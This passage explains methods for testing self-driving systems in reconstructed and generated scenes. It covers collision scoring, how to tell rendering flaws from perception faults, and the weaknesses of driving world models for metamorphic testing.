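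A run without a collision scores 5. Otherwise, the score is

4 · max(0, 1 − vᵢ/vᵣ),

where vᵢ is the speed of impact and vᵣ is what it would have been without any reaction. Halving the impact speed earns 2 points. Two leading driving models of the time, UniAD and VAD, failed badly. The following year, *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025) reported the best result so far against an oncoming vehicle, with an average of 2.38. Since every avoided crash earns 5 points, that model can have avoided at most 48 percent of them.

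Braking alone cannot prevent the crash with an oncoming vehicle. The car has to steer away from the recorded path, so it receives worse images than a car that stays in its lane and crashes. This distortion can also make a small mistake grow. A car that drifts half a meter receives a slightly distorted image of the road, steers slightly wrong and drifts further, although it might have recovered on the real road.

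Metamorphic tests have an additional problem when the source run stays on the recorded path and the follow-up run swerves around an inserted car, because the two runs then differ in image quality as well as in the insertion.

### Rendering flaw or perception fault

A tester can separate these causes by running the system on an unedited reconstruction as well as on the real and the edited images. Suppose the tester inserts a parked van and the system then loses a cyclist who was in the original recording, with a clear view of her in all three versions:

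| Real photograph | Unedited reconstruction | With the van | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | Missed | Missed | Rendering flaw |
| Missed | Missed | Missed | A weakness that has nothing to do with the van |
| Found | Found | Missed | The van, or a flaw in how it was inserted |

In the third case, the tester can insert a vehicle that the same renderer reconstructed from another drive, or move the van slightly. If the cyclist disappears only with one van in one position, an artifact is more likely than if she disappears next to any large vehicle.

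No real photographs exist for camera positions off the recorded path, but the tester can render the unedited scene from the follow-up's camera positions. If the system fails there too, the inserted object is not the cause, but either the rendering or the unfamiliar view could be. Driving the same street again in the other lane would show which one is responsible on that street, and a few such drives would show how far from the path the results can be trusted.

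The system's intermediate outputs can also help show whether a rendering flaw caused a failure. UniAD and VAD report the objects they detect before they plan a path, and Ljungbergh and colleagues found that the two models often perceived their surroundings accurately and crashed anyway. If a model places the oncoming car correctly and still drives into it, bad rendering is an unlikely cause. It remains possible because these planners use internal features as well as the reported objects, and a rendering flaw could distort those features.

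### Driving world models

A driving world model is a neural network that generates the next frames of a video from earlier frames and the car's movements, without using a 3D scene. It can draw the side of a truck that no camera recorded and show a pedestrian's legs moving. *AutoMT* used such a model, VISTA, to turn one edited photograph into a second of video, which drivers rated as moderately realistic. Newer simulators, such as those *WM-Cov* deals with, generate the video while the system drives.

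A world model's lack of stored geometry is a serious drawback for metamorphic testing. A reconstruction stores one position for every parked car, so the source and follow-up show the same street unless the tester changes it. Without stored positions, a world model may widen the road, drop a distant cyclist or bring back a car in a different color after it has been out of view. It also gives the tester no list of objects for working out the expected output.

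The control that works for reconstructions is weaker here. A tester can generate one video from the edited photograph and another from the original, then compare the system's behavior on the two. This is fairer than comparing a generated video with a recorded one, but the model may generate different surroundings in each video. The tester should therefore generate several videos from each photograph, and suspect the edit only if the behavior differs more between the two groups than within them.

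Simple geometry can expose some of the errors. If the car drives at 10 meters per second towards a sign 30 meters away, the sign should appear 1.5 times as large after one second. If it appears only 1.2 times as large, the video shows the car moving 5 meters instead of 10. A relation that requires the car to slow down for an added pedestrian would then be unfair, because a system that estimates its speed from the images would calculate that the car was already driving slowly.
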